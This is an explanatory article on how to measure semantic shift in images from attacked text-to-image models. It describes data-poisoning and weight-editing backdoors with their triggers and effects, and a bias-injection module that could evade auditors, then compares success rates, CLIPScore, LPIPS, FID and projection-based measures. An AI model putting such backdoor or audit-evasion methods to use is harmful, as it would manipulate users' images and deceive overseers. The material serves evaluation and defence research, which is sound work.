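# Measuring semantic shift in generated images when attack success rate does not apply

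## Image generators, the attacks on them and what semantic shift means

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Midjourney, generates an image from a written prompt and random starting noise. Researchers have found many ways to tamper with these models, and they usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked outputs that pass a yes-or-no test chosen in advance. Such a test is easy to write for an attack that turns dogs into birds, but much harder for one that makes pictures of people slightly gloomier or makes one sort of person appear more often, because each picture still shows what the user asked for. Several other measures exist for these cases.

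### From prompt to picture

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the design of Stable Diffusion, which passes a prompt such as "a president writing a letter" through a series of networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide generation. In version 2.1, these form a grid with 1,024 numbers for each of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). The denoiser starts with a block of random noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by the vectors. The result is a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels.

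Newer models keep this design but make its parts larger. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) uses a language model of 20 billion parameters as its text encoder and runs the denoiser for 20 steps by default. Another language model first rewrites short requests into long, detailed prompts, a step the team calls standard practice. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) counts three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. Multiple encoders and prompt rewriting complicate measurement a little, because one prompt may have several embeddings and the prompt that reaches the encoder may differ from the one the user typed.

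The seed is a number that fixes the random starting noise, so that anyone can repeat a generation. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of making five different pictures of tulips by running the same prompt from five different samples of noise. The noise influences much of the result. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a lion and a cat generated from the same noise often share their pose, colours and composition. Some seeds also produce correct images more often than others. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was prompted for four objects of a given kind, seed 50 gave 14 correct images out of 16 and seed 23 gave only 3.

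After the starting noise, there need be no further element of chance. *CLaW* (2026), a paper on watermarking, describes how current models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX work. Write ε for the noise and z₀ for the finished, still compressed picture. Training places a straight line between the two,

z(t) = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀, with t running from 0 to 1,

and teaches the network the velocity along that line, z₀ − ε. To generate, the model starts at pure noise and follows the learned velocity in small steps until t reaches 1. If the sampler (the procedure that takes the steps) adds nothing of its own, then the weights, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture completely. Some samplers do inject fresh noise at every step, and they need more care.

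### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

An embedding is a vector by which a neural network represents an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose a toy network represents each image with two numbers. A smiling student gets (4, 3), a serious student (3, 4) and an empty street (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 between the two students and (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0 between the smiling student and the street. Doubling the first vector to (8, 6) would not change either result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Papers often report one minus the cosine as a distance, which is 0.04 for the two students. This distance does not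 show that the difference is in the faces, or which student is smiling.

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into a shared embedding space. OpenAI, which released CLIP in 2021, trained it on 400 million captioned images to place each image near its own caption and away from other captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

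CLIP has two roles in this field that are easy to confuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text half as its text encoder, which an attacker may alter. Researchers also use CLIP separately to score finished images, and for that they need an unaltered copy.

### Where the attacks act

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and its trigger is the word or symbol in the prompt that sets it off. When the trigger is absent, the attacker wants the model to behave as it did before. Many attacks on image generators are backdoors, though some attacks have no trigger. Sorting the attacks by where the attacker intervenes helps with measurement.

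An attacker can tamper with a model's training data. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a set that included images sharing a visual feature their captions didn't mention. The trigger was a pair of ordinary words, "president" and "writing". When a prompt contained both, the model tended to draw a bald man in a red tie. A defender who tests only single words will probably miss such a trigger.

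Other attackers change the weights directly and pass the altered model on. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) divides backdoors into those in the text encoder and those in the denoiser. Chen and colleagues planted working backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 by training fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the text encoders contain. Poisoning the training data also changes the weights, but the attacker needs access to the data rather than to the model.

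An attacker can also leave both networks unchanged and alter the prompt embedding as it passes between them. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small module between the text encoder and the denoiser. The module needs no trigger. It takes a direction that represents an attribute such as a negative mood, adjusts it to suit each prompt, and adds it to the prompt's vectors. A company that offers image generation online could switch the module on for some customers and off for others, and an auditor who examined only the encoder and the denoiser would find nothing wrong.

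Finally, the wording of a prompt can draw out biases that a clean model already has. Huang and colleagues point out that this approach cannot introduce a bias of the attacker's choosing. Wording also matters for backdoors, because the trigger has to get into the prompt. This can happen when people copy prompts from strangers or use rewriting tools that add text they may never see.

### Semantic shift as a comparison

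Semantic shift is a change in what an image or a set of images conveys, relative to what the clean model would have produced. A gloomy picture is therefore not evidence of shift if the clean model would have drawn the same scene just as gloomily. Some shifts exist only in sets of images. For prompts that contained both "Chinese" and "eating", Naseh and colleagues wanted their attacked model to draw old people. It did so in 68.8% of images, but the clean model had already done so in 43.9%, so one picture of an elderly diner could not show which model had made it.

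With an image generator, it is easy to see what would have happened without an attack. Paired generation makes one image with the clean model and one with the attacked model, using the same prompt and seed. If G(θ, p, s) is the image that weights θ produce from prompt p and seed s, the pair is G(θ, p, s) and G(θ′, p, s), where θ are the clean weights and θ′ the attacked ones. Any difference between the two images must then come from the change in weights. This inference fails if the seeds differ. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new seed alone can greatly change composition, visual quality and how faithfully the image follows the prompt.

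Attacks that don't change the weights fit the same scheme if "the model" means everything between the user's prompt and the finished image, including any rewriting tool or inserted module. If the attack only changes the prompt's wording, the pair comes from running one model twice with the same seed, once with the intended prompt and once with the altered one.

Pairs are useful, though, only if the two models draw nearly the same picture when the attack is inactive. Otherwise, a small change of mood is hard to distinguish from the other differences between the pictures. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, largely meet this condition when they start from the same noise. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on the same small images with different architectures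 and procedures. From identical noise, even the least similar two models produced matching pictures about 70% of the time, where a match meant a score above 0.6 on a detector of copied images. Older types of generator did not show this consistency. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found it in versions of Stable Diffusion as well.

If a sampler adds noise at every step, two images form a matched pair only when that injected noise is the same for both, as well as the starting noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) compared two small face generators trained on different photographs. The generators' images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when the injected noise was the same and 0.02 when it differed. Changing the starting noise had little effect, leaving a similarity of 0.89 when the injected noise was held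 fixed. Using the same seed normally fixes both kinds of noise, provided that the two runs draw their random numbers in the same order.

An attacked model is usually a lightly altered copy of the clean one, so its pairs should match better than those of two unrelated models. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned part of a pretrained model on a small set of images and found that it agreed less well with a model trained from scratch on the same set. They were not comparing clean and attacked models, but poisoned sets are often small too, so fine-tuning on them may also reduce agreement. It is therefore sensible to include control prompts unrelated to the attack's target and measure how much their pairs differ. Chen and Zhu did this in their study of backdoors that target a visual style, using 120 prompts close to the target and 120 neutral ones, all under matched seeds.

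### Three kinds of change

Sometimes the attack replaces the subject. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the prompt describes a dog on a bench, a look-alike Cyrillic letter serves as the trigger, and the image shows a bird on a bench. Other attacks of this kind replace the whole scene or the action in it. Anyone who has read the prompt can see that the image contradicts it.

In other cases, the attack keeps the subject but changes an attribute that the prompt didn't specify. The president is still writing, for example, but his hair or tie is different. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) gives a commercial example, in which a model adds a Nike logo to the image whenever the prompt contains the word "boy". The model still scored well on standard tests of image quality and prompt match, as expected, because a boy in a branded shirt still fits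 the prompt. Evaluators who know about the logo can count how often it appears, but others have no particular reason to look for it.

The hardest kind of shift to define is a change of mood or implication that different details convey in each image. Huang and colleagues' negative direction gave one girl a more serious face but left her pose unchanged. In other pictures it altered someone's posture or objects in the background. They built the direction from prompts about people, yet it also made landscapes drearier. The images share no single visual feature, but each is somewhat bleaker than its clean partner.

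Changes to an open attribute and changes of mood are the label-free manipulations, which alter what an image conveys without moving it from one class label to another. The two can overlap, as when Naseh and colleagues also trained a model to draw a sad student if the prompt mentions a student reading. Sadness is a mood, but it shows in the student's face, so an observer could count the images that have it.

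Any of these changes can also occur without an attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning alters behaviour it was not meant to alter, which is why the method in *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025) keeps the fine-tuned network's predictions on older material close to the original's. The Microsoft team found that performance on some inputs got worse unless its later training covered a wide range of prompts. An attack can also have effects that the attacker did not want. Chen and Zhu examined an encoder with a backdoor meant to produce black-and-white images when the prompt contained a trigger. They found that a request for a black-and-white photo of a cat, without the trigger, produced a colour image. Researchers may also plant a bias for benign reasons. *AutoDebias* (2025) used the method of Naseh and colleagues to create test cases for a tool that removes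 bias.

Paired generation can rule out chance as an explanation for a shift, because both images start from the same random draw. A measure of shift cannot distinguish the other innocent explanations from intent, because a drearier landscape gets the same score regardless of who made the model or why. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as captions that consistently omit the same feature or a module that runs only for certain customers.

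## What attack success rate counts and where the count fails

Attack success rate is an average of yes-or-no verdicts. An evaluator takes N outputs of the attacked model, x₁ to x_N, and applies a success test T, which gives 1 if an output passes and 0 if it fails:

ASR = [T(x₁) + T(x₂) + … + T(x_N)] / N

Everything of interest is in T, so two papers can both report an attack success rate and measure quite different things.

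### The count in image classification

The measure comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each photo one label from a fixed list. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the photo and hopes that the label changes. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, write this version out under the name of fooling rate:

fooling rate = (1/N) Σ 1[label before ≠ label after]

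Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The test suits the task because users of a classifier see only the label. The rate is also zero without an attack, because the classifier always gives the same photo the same label.

The attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that alters photos so that a classifier gives them a label the attacker chose. On ImageNet, a collection of photos with 1,000 labels, the average success rate was 67.14% when the chosen label had to rank first and 95.43% when it only had to be in the top five.

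If the attacker only wants to remove the original label, checking the top five predictions makes the test stricter. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) measured this in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will flip a label. Its success rate was 98% when the original label had to lose first place and 35% when it had to leave the top five.

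### From labels to pictures

An image generator returns a picture without a label, so researchers need another network to classify it. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) used CLIP. The attack in that paper alters a prompt but keeps the noun that names the subject. For example, it changed "a photo of a silver salmon" to "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather", and Stable Diffusion drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. CLIP assigned each picture to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the attack counted as a success if that class was not the original subject. Du and colleagues divided the number of successes by the 1,000 classes they had attacked, and reported success rates of 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones.

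This resembles the fooling rate, but it compares the picture with a word in the prompt instead of comparing two outputs. The attack therefore counts as a success whenever the picture fails to show the subject, even if the clean model would have failed too. The test also uses only CLIP's top class. One altered prompt includes "a sea lion and a spaniel", and a picture showing both animals would count as a success whenever CLIP ranked the spaniel higher.

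In their study of Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues tested whether images showed what the attacker wanted, without testing whether what the user wanted was missing. For objects and styles, they fine-tuned CLIP as a yes-or-no classifier for each target. To train the style classifiers, they used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate two images from each of a set of ordinary captions, one with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added and one without. For attacks that replace the whole scene or an action, they asked BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images, whether there was a white teapot, for instance, or whether the people were touching the animal. Their lightweight attack scored 99% for scenes, 99% for objects, 100% for styles and 77% for actions, and the clean model scored 0 on all four.

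A picture of nothing recognisable would probably pass Du and colleagues' test but fail Chen and colleagues' test. Both tests rely on a noun, style or action that someone can name beforehand.

### Where the count fails

**No target label exists.** If an attack makes pictures of students gloomier, CLIP would still classify each one as a student, so the test from *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* would count the attack as a failure. An evaluator could test for sadness instead, but would then have to decide how sad a picture must be to count as a success.

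*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of problem for attacks on AI systems. Its main example is jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request so that the system complies. The paper separates the ideal criterion of success from the judge that stands in for it, which may be a person, a model or a keyword search. A rate is informative only if the criterion is defensible and the judge follows it closely. The paper's example of a precise but irrelevant criterion is to define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Every judge would agree on the count, but it would have no bearing on safety. Someone who can't define bleakness may similarly be tempted to count grey skies because they are easy to count.

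**The change takes a different visible form in each image.** The implicit-bias attack of Huang and colleagues changed a face in one picture and the background in another, so a test for either detail would miss the other. A longer checklist that counted any picture with a frown, slumped shoulders, rain or a wilted plant as a success would catch more of these changes, but it would also flag many ordinary pictures. If ten independent details each appear in 10% of clean images, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of clean images contain at least one of them and would be counted as successes.

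**The clean model's images already pass the test some of the time.** Chen and colleagues could ignore this because a clean model seldom draws an Atari game machine when the prompt doesn't mention one. But it does draw old people and overcast skies without being prompted to, so studies of bias rates also report the clean model's rate.

Du and colleagues report no success rate for unaltered prompts, but they do report one for prompts with randomly changed words. These random changes counted as successful for 79.2% of short prompts and 41.4% of long ones. The attack's overall success rate was higher on short prompts, but it gained about 12 points over random changes there, compared with about 40 on long prompts. Du and colleagues explain that almost any change disrupts a short prompt.

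Subtracting a baseline helps, but it gives only the net change. If an attack removes the smile from ten pictures and adds one to ten others, the difference is zero even though twenty pictures have changed.

Attack success rate ignores how much each image changes. Suppose each image gets a sadness score from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds when it raises that score past 0.5. An image that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, but one that moves from 0.10 to 0.45 does not. An attack that shifts every image moderately may therefore have a success rate close to zero, while one that pushes a few borderline images past the threshold appears to work.

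For a backdoor, attack success rate is averaged only over images generated from prompts that contain the trigger, so it misses any damage to images from other prompts. Chen and Zhu call this a "blind spot" of the measure.

### One attack with three success rates

An invented example shows several of these failures together. An evaluator uses paired generation to make 100 pairs of pictures of people outdoors, and the attacked picture in each pair is a little sadder than the other. The change is in the face in 40 pairs, in the sky in 35, and in something else in the other 25, such as slumped shoulders or an empty chair beside the person. The evaluator has a smile classifier and a grey-sky detector, both of which are always correct. The evaluator also has a judge model, a multimodal language model that compares the pictures in each pair and must choose the sadder one.

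| Test | Passes without an attack | Passes with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The person is not smiling | 30 | 58 |
| The sky is grey | 20 | 45 |
| The attacked picture is the sadder of the pair | 50 (by chance) | 90 |

The same 100 pictures thus give success rates of 58%, 45% and 90%. Of the 40 people whose faces changed, 28 stopped smiling. The other 12 already weren't smiling and now look more downcast, so the classifier's output for them stays the same. 25 skies turned from blue to grey, and 10 that were already grey became darker. Together, the two detectors register a change in 53 pairs and miss the other 47, although those pictures are sadder too.

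The choice of test would also determine which of two attacks looked stronger. A rival attack that changed only faces could easily beat this one on the smile classifier but would gain nothing on the sky detector, and neither result would show which attack had made the pictures sadder.

### Grading a label change by its meaning

Researchers who worked on classifiers were already bothered that the count ignores how large an error is. Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on a photo of a mixing bowl. One made the classifier label it eggnog, a drink that usually appears in a bowl, and another made it choose "viaduct". Fooling rate counts the two errors equally. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, so an attack can also get much of its score by changing the label from one breed to another.

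To grade the errors, they used Wu-Palmer similarity, a measure of how close two words are in a hierarchy such as WordNet, where "terrier" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". If c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, then

Wup(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where depth is the number of levels from the top. Take two breeds at level 10 that meet at "dog" on level 9 (the levels are made up). Their similarity is 18/20 = 0.9. A breed at level 10 and a bridge at level 6 that meet only at "object" on level 2 get 4/16 = 0.25. Mopuri and colleagues counted an error as semantic damage when the similarity of the old and new labels was below 0.7, a mark that 95% of ImageNet's label pairs fall under.

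In a test on 10,000 photos that the classifiers had labelled correctly before the attacks, DeepFool had a high fooling rate but did some of the least semantic damage. In almost every case, it only swapped the classifier's first and second choices. Attacks that add one fixed pattern to every photo consistently did more damage.

Shamsabadi and colleagues adopted the same measure and added a simpler one. They sorted the 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and counted an attack as successful only if the new label belonged to a different group. On the classifier ResNet50, this lowered the success rate of the Basic Iterative Method, which alters the photo in small repeated steps, from 100% to 40.5%, and that of DeepFool from 98.3% to 35.8%. The Basic Iterative Method changed the labels of 336 of the 390 dog photos to other breeds, which accounts for part of its drop.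 The researchers' own attack, designed to push photos out of their original group, scored close to 100% on either count.

These measures improve on the fooling rate for classifiers because they separate attacks that it scores alike. They help much less with pictures whose mood has changed. Wu-Palmer similarity compares two labels, and a cheerful student and a miserable one are both labelled "student", so their similarity is 1 and the damage is 0. Distance between words also doesn't reliably match what people see. Brain coral and jackfruit have a similarity of only 0.46, so confusing them counts as damage, although Mopuri and colleagues note that the two look alike. The evaluator also has to choose the threshold, which turns each graded similarity back into a yes or a no. When Mopuri and colleagues lowered it for one classifier, the differences between the attacks almost disappeared.

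### Where a yes-or-no question is enough

Attack success rate is still worth using where it fits, such as when an attack replaces a dog on a bench with a bird. Nearly everyone will agree on whether there is a bird, the clean model hardly ever draws one there, and the bird's size matters little. The same is true of a planted logo that the evaluator knows about.

In such cases, researchers can use the rate to answer practical questions directly. Chen and colleagues found that altering one of the three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 was enough to replace an object in 100% of images. Replacing the whole scene was harder, with a success rate of 70% using two encoders and 98% using all three. Some older attacks also worked poorly on a larger model. EvilEdit, which edits the denoiser's weights, replaced the object in 100% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 46% on its successor SDXL. Another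 method fell from 92% to 6%. These comparisons are easy to understand and reasonably fair, because each pair of figures comes from the same kind of attack and the same kind of test.

More formally, Chouldechova and colleagues consider two success rates comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. By that standard, the gap between 100% for styles and 77% for actions is harder to interpret, because a trained classifier judged the styles and a question-answering model judged the actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that actions are harder to manipulate. That may well be right, but BLIP-VQA may also have missed some pictures in which a hand was touching an animal. The clean model's score of 0 suggests that the question rarely gets a false yes, but it doesn't show how often the answer is a false no. One way to find out would be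 to prompt the clean model explicitly for the action and count how many of those pictures pass.

A pairwise question, like the judge model's in the invented example, extends the rate to changes of mood. The evaluator shows the judge a clean picture and its attacked partner, in random order, and asks which is sadder:

pairwise rate = (1/N) Σ 1[the judge chooses the attacked picture]

Comparing images in pairs removes several of the difficulties. The judge can go by the face in one pair and the sky in the next, without having to set a threshold for sadness, and every comparison includes the clean model. If the attack has no effect, the rate should be close to 50%, so 50% is the baseline.

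But the evaluator still has to think of asking about sadness. If the attack had made the people look richer instead, the answers about sadness could stay near 50% and the evaluator might conclude that nothing had happened. Prompts without the trigger are counted only if the evaluator deliberately includes them.

The pairwise rate also doesn't measure how large the shift is. In the example, all 100 pictures were slightly sadder and the judge chose the attacked one 90 times. An attack that left 20 pictures unchanged and made the other 80 miserable would also score about 90%, because the judge would choose correctly in those 80 pairs and, by guessing, in about half of the other 20. Making those 80 pictures even sadder would not raise the rate.

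## Distances between images and between an image and its prompt

Unlike the pairwise question, distance measures don't require naming a quality to compare. They compare two images, an image and a text, or two sets of images, and give a number that may change no matter what the attack altered. It is usually impossible to tell from the number alone what the alteration was.

### An image against its prompt

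CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions that software had written for photographs. CLIP turns the image into an embedding v and the caption into an embedding c, and the score is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The score for a set of images is the average of the individual images' scores. The theoretical range is 0 to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out. In practice, Hessel and colleagues usually saw cosines between 0 and about 0.4, and they chose the factor 2.5 to stretch these to roughly 0 to 1. Researchers who evaluate image generators use the prompt instead of a caption and often drop the factor, as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) does. The same picture can therefore score 0.28 in one paper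 and 0.70 in another.

CLIPScore responds mainly to whether the picture contains the things the text names. In one test, each of 32,000 photographs had a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore ranked the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 250 of their own photographs, which had never been online, with two machine-written captions for each. It matched the majority preference of their three raters in 86% of cases, not far below the 93% agreement among people.

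CLIPScore did much worse on captions that convey a tone. One data set contained comments that people had written in a given personality, such as dramatic or sad. Raters found these more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain description a higher score 80% of the time. When both captions were expressive, it matched the raters' choice in 57% of cases, no better than a rule based only on length. These tests used captions rather than generated pictures, but they suggest that CLIPScore may be a poor measure of mood. A gloomier picture of a student still fits the prompt "a photo of a student", so its score may not fall. CLIP scores barely changed under the implicit-bias attack of Huang and colleagues.

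Swapping nouns doesn't test whether the score reflects word order or the relations between objects. Chen and Zhu warn that CLIP similarities can miss compositional mismatches, where the right elements appear in the wrong arrangement. For instance, a picture of a dog chasing a man contains everything in the prompt "a man chasing a dog". A nearly unchanged embedding therefore doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same. Word order still has some effect on CLIP. Du and colleagues rearranged the words "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in a simple list and concluded that position affects what Stable Diffusion generates. The lists all mean the same to a person, so the embedding can change even when the meaning does not.

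### One image against another

An evaluator can compare a clean image with its attacked counterpart, without using the prompt, by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) calls this measure CLIP-I when the embeddings come from CLIP, and uses CLIP-T for the comparison between an image and a text. DINO, a network trained on images without captions, is another common choice for the embeddings. CLIP and DINO each give one vector for the whole image, so they are suited to measuring changes in content but can miss fine detail.

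SSIM, the structural similarity index, uses no neural network. It slides a small window over both images and compares the pixels at the same position:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Du and colleagues used SSIM to compare the image at each denoising step with the finished one and see how quickly objects take shape. SSIM works well for this because the layout stays the same. But if an attacked model draws the same student slightly further to the left, SSIM falls a lot, while turning a smile into a frown affects only the few windows around the mouth.

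LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a classifier such as AlexNet and compares the activations inside it. In the version that *AtteConDA* (2026) uses, written out position by position, the distance is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(y)ₚ)‖²

where φₗ(x)ₚ holds the activations of layer l at position p on a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions, and wₗ gives some activations more weight than others. The activations describe edges and textures, which makes LPIPS less literal than SSIM. It still works patch by patch, and Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, argue that such measures miss differences in layout, pose and content.

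Fu and colleagues built DreamSim to come closer to human judgement of image similarity. They used Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variants from the same prompt, and asked people which variant looked more like the reference. They kept the 20,019 triplets that had at least six votes, all for the same variant. They then joined the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and fine-tuned the networks to make the cosine distance match people's choices. DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time, compared with about 90% for DINO without this tuning and less for LPIPS.

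The 96% applies to clear cases, because Fu and colleagues discarded triplets on which people disagreed, and people may well disagree about a slight change of mood. Their prompts named only a category of object or scene, so the data was not designed to vary mood. They also found that DreamSim depends more on an image's foreground than on its background. That is sensible for judging overall likeness, but an attack that darkens the sky behind a student could produce a smaller distance than one that changes the student's coat.

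### One set against another

The best-known measure for whole sets is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An evaluator passes every image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records its internal features. For each set, the evaluator then computes the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The distance is

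FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so the distance grows when the averages or the spreads differ. Most papers compare generated images with real photographs and read a low FID as a sign of realism. For semantic shift, the clean model's images make a better reference, since photographs have biases of their own and an attack could bring the pictures closer to them.

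FID uses only the averages and covariances of image features, so it misses any other difference. Suppose a single feature represents mood, and half of the clean images score −1 and half +1. Three quarters of the attacked model's images score 0, an eighth score −2 and an eighth score +2. Both sets have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the FID is 0, even though an eighth of the attacked images are gloomier than any clean image.

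The kernel inception distance (KID) avoids the assumption that features follow a bell-shaped distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares images in pairs:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The kernel k measures how alike two images are. The averages are over pairs within the first set, pairs within the second, and pairs with one image from each. If both sets come from the same source, images from different sets are as alike as images from the same set, and the total is close to zero. KID applies a polynomial kernel to Inception features. *M3-Score* (2026) describes KID's estimate as unbiased, which means that a small sample doesn't make it too high or too low on average. KID would still miss the change in the mood example, because its usual cubic kernel only detects differences in the averages of the first three powers of the feature,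 and these are the same for both sets.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, propose CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP and uses a Gaussian kernel. Given enough images, that kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, including the one in the example. Jayasumana and colleagues argue that Inception represents the varied output of modern generators poorly, that FID's bell-curve assumption is false and that FID needs too many images. They also found that FID contradicted human ratings and gave inconsistent results when the sample size changed.

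FID also has practical problems. *TRIG* (2026) reports that Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed that careless resizing and compression change the score, and that Chong and Forsyth showed that its bias depends on the model under evaluation. So using equally large samples from a clean and an attacked model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The choice of features matters too. Inception was trained to classify objects such as animals and products, and *MM2Latent* (2024) calls it less effective for faces, which is a serious drawback if the attack changes who appears in the pictures. In *BRICS* (2023), the generator Projected GAN had the best FID of the models compared but the worst CLIP-FID, which applies the same formula to CLIP embeddings.

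None of these measures matches pictures to their prompts. If an attack made pictures of nurses gloomier and pictures of bankers brighter by the same amount, the whole set might look unchanged. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) makes a related objection, that a single global comparison does not account for the number, size and mix of objects, and proposes comparing images within groups. Grouping by prompt would help when measuring attacks too. FID can also stay flat while images of a few concepts get much worse, because those concepts make up a tiny part of any general collection of prompts.

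### Why distance is not meaning

A toy embedding that gives each image three numbers illustrates a problem with all the distances. The numbers measure how clearly the image shows a student, how gloomy it is and how cluttered its background is.

| Image | Student | Gloom | Clutter | Cosine with the clean image | Straight-line distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
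| First attack | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Second attack | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |

The cosine is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8 for both attacks, so no threshold could flag the gloomy picture and pass the cluttered one. A more cheerful picture at (4, −3, 0) would be just as far away. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) makes a similar criticism of measures that use raw embeddings, which can show that a generator performs poorly but not how.

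This problem is worse in real embeddings because they have far more numbers. The version of CLIP behind CLIPScore uses 512. If an attack moves a picture by 1 in the direction of gloom while 500 other directions each change by a harmless 0.1, the small changes alone add up to a distance of √(500 × 0.01), or about 2.2, so most of the total would come from differences nobody cares about.

### Measuring along one direction

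The remedy is to measure movement along a chosen direction and ignore the rest. The evaluator collects examples of two opposite qualities, such as gloomy and cheerful, and averages the embeddings of each group. If ā and b̄ are the two averages, then

d = (ā − b̄) / ‖ā − b̄‖

shift = (e′ − e) · d

where e is the embedding of the clean image and e′ that of the attacked one. In the toy example, the direction of gloom is (0, 1, 0). The shift is 3 for the gloomy picture, 0 for the cluttered one and −3 for the cheerful one.

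The examples can be texts or images. Texts are easy to write, and if they are worded alike ("a gloomy photo of a student", "a cheerful photo of a student"), the student largely cancels out. They require an embedding space that texts and images share, such as CLIP's. Images also work with DINO, but the direction then includes anything else that differs between the groups. Suppose the gloomy images have more cluttered backgrounds, so that their average is (4, 2, 1) and the cheerful average is (4, −2, −1). The direction becomes (0, 2, 1) / √5. The first attack now scores 2.7, and the second scores 1.3 although its mood hasn't changed. Evaluators can reduce this error by generating both groups from matched prompts and seeds, and can check for it by testing the direction on pictures that differ only in background.

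Someone still has to name the quality being measured, as with the pairwise question to a judge model. The projection gives the size and sign of the shift without needing a threshold. It can also count a frown in one picture and a grey sky in another toward the same shift, if the network places both in roughly the same direction.

### The association test of T2IAT

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a projection closely related to this one to measure stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They modelled their procedure on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories.

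To test whether the model associates science with men, they generated images from neutral prompts such as "a person studying science", then from versions that used words such as "man" or "woman". Each neutral image x gets an association score:

Asc(x) = average cos(x, a) − average cos(x, b)

where a runs over the male images and b over the female ones, all embedded with CLIP. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine is just a dot product, so Asc(x) = x · (ā − b̄). This is the projection of x onto the line between the two groups, multiplied by the distance between their averages. Wang and colleagues did the same for the arts, with separate male and female images, and subtracted:

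S = average Asc(x) over science images − average Asc(y) over arts images

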